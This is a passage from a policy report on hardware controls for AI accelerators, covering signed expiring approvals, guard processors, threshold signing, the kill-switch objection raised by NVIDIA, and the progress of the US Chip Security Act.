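Aarne and Petrie propose two further remedies. In the first, guard processors send out signed reports of their firmware version. A would have to prove that its accelerators run version 8, and rollback protection would prevent them from returning to version 7. However, A could keep some accelerators running version 7 in a secret data centre and claim that they cannot report because they were lost in transit.

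The other remedy is to keep each approver's private key inside its own guard processor. The processor would add a serial number or time stamp to every approval and record what it had signed. If A had already signed version 8, A's processor would not sign a conflicting extension of version 7.

Aarne and Petrie leave the details of the signing device to further research, and several are difficult:

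- **Copies of the key.** If A has a copy outside the device, it can sign whatever it likes. The device would have to generate the key itself, perhaps with inspectors from B and C present.
- **Backups.** If the only signing device fails, its key is lost. But if there are two with the same key and separate records, A can sign version 8 with one and the extension with the other.
- **Legitimate overlap.** Owners cannot all install version 8 at the same moment, so version 7 has to remain valid for a while. The device would need a rule for how much overlap to allow.

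### One accelerator or the whole fleet

Refusing to renew approval for one stolen accelerator is a much smaller use of the approver's authority than letting approval lapse for every accelerator. To refuse one device, the approver needs a way to tell it apart from the others.

If each device has its own approval, the approver can cut off a missing device by no longer issuing approvals for it. An approval for the whole fleet would also work on a stolen accelerator, since the thief can copy the file. To prevent this, the approver could include a list of excluded device IDs in the approval, covered by the same signatures. A guard processor that found its own ID on the list would reject the approval. A list of 10,000 16-byte IDs would take up only 160 kilobytes. This method is a reconstruction, and it would also let two colluding states exclude all of C's accelerators. A fixed maximum length for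 the list would limit how many they could exclude.

Required renewal also partly closes the gap left by firmware reports. Suppose A reports 500 accelerators as lost in transit but has moved them to a secret data centre. Once the approvers stop renewing them, they will work for at most another 37 days under the earlier 30-day schedule, plus the time covered by any approvals A has in reserve. A cannot request more approvals without admitting that it still has the accelerators.

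Withholding renewals works only if A cannot renew the accelerators on its own. If A's signature were enough, A could report the 500 accelerators as missing and then sign their approvals itself. Withholding renewals also does not stop accelerators whose guard processors A has already defeated.

A false report could lead the approver to withhold renewal from an honest owner. A business rival might claim that the owner's accelerators were stolen, or an exporter might confuse two shipments. To check the report, the approver could send the accelerator a random challenge. A signed reply would show that the accelerator still works but not who has it or where it is, so the approver would also need a location check or an inspection.

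The owner also needs time to contest the report. If the approver doesn't disclose a refusal until the next renewal is due, an owner on the 30-day schedule learns of it on day 20 and has 17 days left. The outage tolerance is therefore also the time available for an appeal. With daily approvals and no grace period, an accelerator could stop before anyone had read the complaint.

### The case for a veto

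Aarne and Petrie also present the view that a single state's ability to stop every accelerator, discussed so far only as a danger, is desirable. On this view, AI development could affect all of humanity and might threaten its survival, so it should perhaps continue only with the consent of every major party. Requiring all approvers to renew would enforce this by stopping frontier development unless they all agreed to let it continue.

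The argument is stronger if only accelerators used for research need renewals, an option described earlier, because a mistaken or selfish veto would then do much less damage.

But a state can veto a renewal for reasons other than caution. A state that has fallen behind in AI could use a veto to gain time, and it would give the same safety arguments as a state with sincere concerns. A veto also does not help people whose governments are not approvers, or whose governments ignore their views.

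Aarne and Petrie also consider the reverse limit, a "ratchet" that lets the rules become only more permissive. The easiest way to build it is to make updates optional, so that owners install only those that benefit them. Time-limited keys would not work with this version, because approvals would never have to expire. A narrower ratchet could keep the expiry dates but prohibit approvers from attaching new conditions to a renewal. Approvers could still demand those conditions privately, because they could refuse to renew.

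### The objection to kill switches

Critics call a mechanism that can disable a device remotely a "kill switch". Their main objection to putting one in AI chips has four premises:

1. Required renewal gives somebody the power to disable accelerators remotely.
2. Eventually, whoever has this power will abuse it, or an attacker will steal it.
3. The damage would be serious because important services depend on the accelerators.
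4. Buyers will expect this and choose other chips.

If all four are true, the mechanism could weaken both the security of the country that required it and the position of its chip industry.

The best-known statement of the objection is NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, from August 2025. The company says its GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors (hidden means of access). It calls such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure. It lists GPUs in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars as examples of what could be at risk. It also expects kill switches to damage trust in American technology.

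NVIDIA cites the example of the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but gave the government a way to obtain the keys. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and NVIDIA argues that the government's access undermined users' confidence.

NVIDIA accepts software that can track or erase a device if the user chooses and controls the software. Its own vGPU licences are also part of a product that customers choose to install. A guard processor that the owner could not remove would not meet NVIDIA's condition of user choice and control.

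The statement appeared during a dispute with China. *Nvidia Firmly Denies Any Secret Backdoors or Kill Switches in Its GPUs* (Kicevski, 2025) reports that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had summoned NVIDIA to explain whether its H20 chips had hidden access points. The United States had recently lifted its export restrictions on the H20, a model made for the Chinese market. *Nvidia warns of disaster* quotes the regulator's claim that US AI experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown functions in NVIDIA's chips. *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (MLex, 2025) describes the blog post as an attempt to reassure regulators and the public.

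The episode supports the premise about buyers, since a suspicion was enough to bring the company before a regulator. It is weaker evidence of what other countries would do, because China was the main target of US export controls and has its own chip industry to promote.

### The US Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill against chip smuggling, is the closest US law has come to this proposal. As of early December 2026 it was not yet law, and none of its published versions directly required a disabling function, though the original version could have led to one.

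The *Chip Security Act*, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would have required advanced AI chips to have location verification before export, starting within 180 days. It would also have ordered the Commerce Department to study further mechanisms, including ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The department would have had to require any mechanism it found appropriate.

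The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that manufacturers would effectively have to install a kill switch. This overstates the clause, which ordered a study and left the decision to the department. But the concern was reasonable, since a favourable finding would have led to a binding requirement. The Center also points out that the same chips would be sold in the United States and allied countries, so attackers who found a flaw could use it there too.

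The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill on 26 March 2026, by a vote of 42 to 0, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. It estimates that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. That money would cover regulations, licensing and reports, but a renewal service for every exported accelerator would also need a signing operation that never missed a deadline.

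In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version of the bill as an amendment to the annual defence bill. That version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), no longer mentions modifying the functions of stolen chips. Its rules of interpretation say that nothing in the section directs the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing makes a device work only in permitted places). The section also does not direct the department to require location verification that needs physical changes to the hardware.

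Under these clauses, the section does not require a kill switch, but they do not clearly prohibit one. Another clause preserves the department's existing enforcement powers. The department would also study possible improvements for several years, including methods to prevent unauthorised use, and could choose whether to require them. Still, the amendment does not support mandatory expiring approvals.

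| Version | Main requirement | Position on disabling chips |
|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, May 2025 | Location verification | Orders a study; any mechanism found appropriate becomes compulsory |
| House amendment, June 2026 | A way to verify whether chips have been illegally diverted | Does not direct the department to require a kill switch |

By July, the bill was also due to be added to the Senate's version of the defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed in early December to include the bill in the final package. People familiar with the matter told her that it had changed very little, but Congress had not yet released or passed the final text. She describes the requirement as location tracking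 or inventory monitoring.

### Replies to the objection

Someone who steals an approver's signing key can keep accelerators running but cannot stop them by signing an approval, because the system has no off signal. To stop them, an attacker has to block renewals for longer than the outage tolerance, which is 17 days in the earlier example. A stolen key is therefore less useful for sabotage than the term "kill switch" suggests, which partly answers the premise about theft.

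There is an exception if approvals have serial numbers that can only rise. A thief could sign an approval that expires very soon and give it the highest possible number. Any accelerator that loaded it would reject every later approval. The guard processor could prevent this by refusing any number more than, say, 100 above the last one. A thief who could sign firmware would be even more dangerous, which is a good reason to use different keys for firmware and renewals.

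If a renewal needs two of three signatures, one hostile government cannot stop the accelerators by refusing to sign, and a thief with one stolen key cannot renew them. This threshold answers part of NVIDIA's complaint about single points of failure. It does not help if two approvers collude, or if a single national regulator controls the renewals, as an export-control scheme would probably require.

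Even with several approvers, every accelerator may contain the same guard processor, with the same hidden flaw. Aarne and Petrie describe a design with two processors, each made by a rival bloc, in which the device locks down if their outputs differ, so a backdoor in one processor would not be enough to evade the rules. But this design would make the kill-switch problem worse, because either bloc could stop the device by making its own processor give a wrong answer. They also advise against letting one bloc build the guard processors for another bloc's accelerators, because a deliberate flaw in the licence mechanism could let the builder restrict the other bloc's chips.

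The comparison with the Clipper chip is only partly fair. Clipper gave the government access to private messages, whereas an approver's signing key cannot decrypt anything. A guard processor's design could also be published, unlike Clipper's, and NVIDIA's statement is mainly about controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent. Aarne and Petrie recommend open-source components and an international review in which the designers justify every choice, because a published design can still hide a subtle weakness. People have suspected the NSA of introducing such weaknesses into two US encryption standards. Openness makes it easier for buyers to trust the chips, but they would still have to accept a control they could not turn off.

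Many of NVIDIA's examples of damage would fall outside a scheme limited to data centres. The House amendment, for instance, excludes chips not designed or marketed for data-centre use, which should exempt those in cars and medical scanners. A hospital that runs its software on rented accelerators would still be exposed to a cutoff.

Whether buyers would avoid such chips depends on their alternatives. A country that could otherwise buy few or no advanced accelerators might accept renewals in exchange for more. The Senate bill includes a similar expectation, that security mechanisms in general will make larger shipments possible. But the House amendment does not apply to chips in the United States. If a renewal requirement had the same limit, only foreign owners would depend on an American approver, which would give them a strong reason to look for other suppliers.

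Location tracking will provide some evidence. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Representative Bill Foster's account that NVIDIA's representatives told him the company could do the tracking. The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

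A few weeks later, NVIDIA announced that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Eastland identifies the software as Fleet Intelligence, which can track processors' locations for US government audits. If those companies keep buying NVIDIA's chips, that will show they accept being tracked, but they may still refuse chips that stop working unless an American official signs a file.
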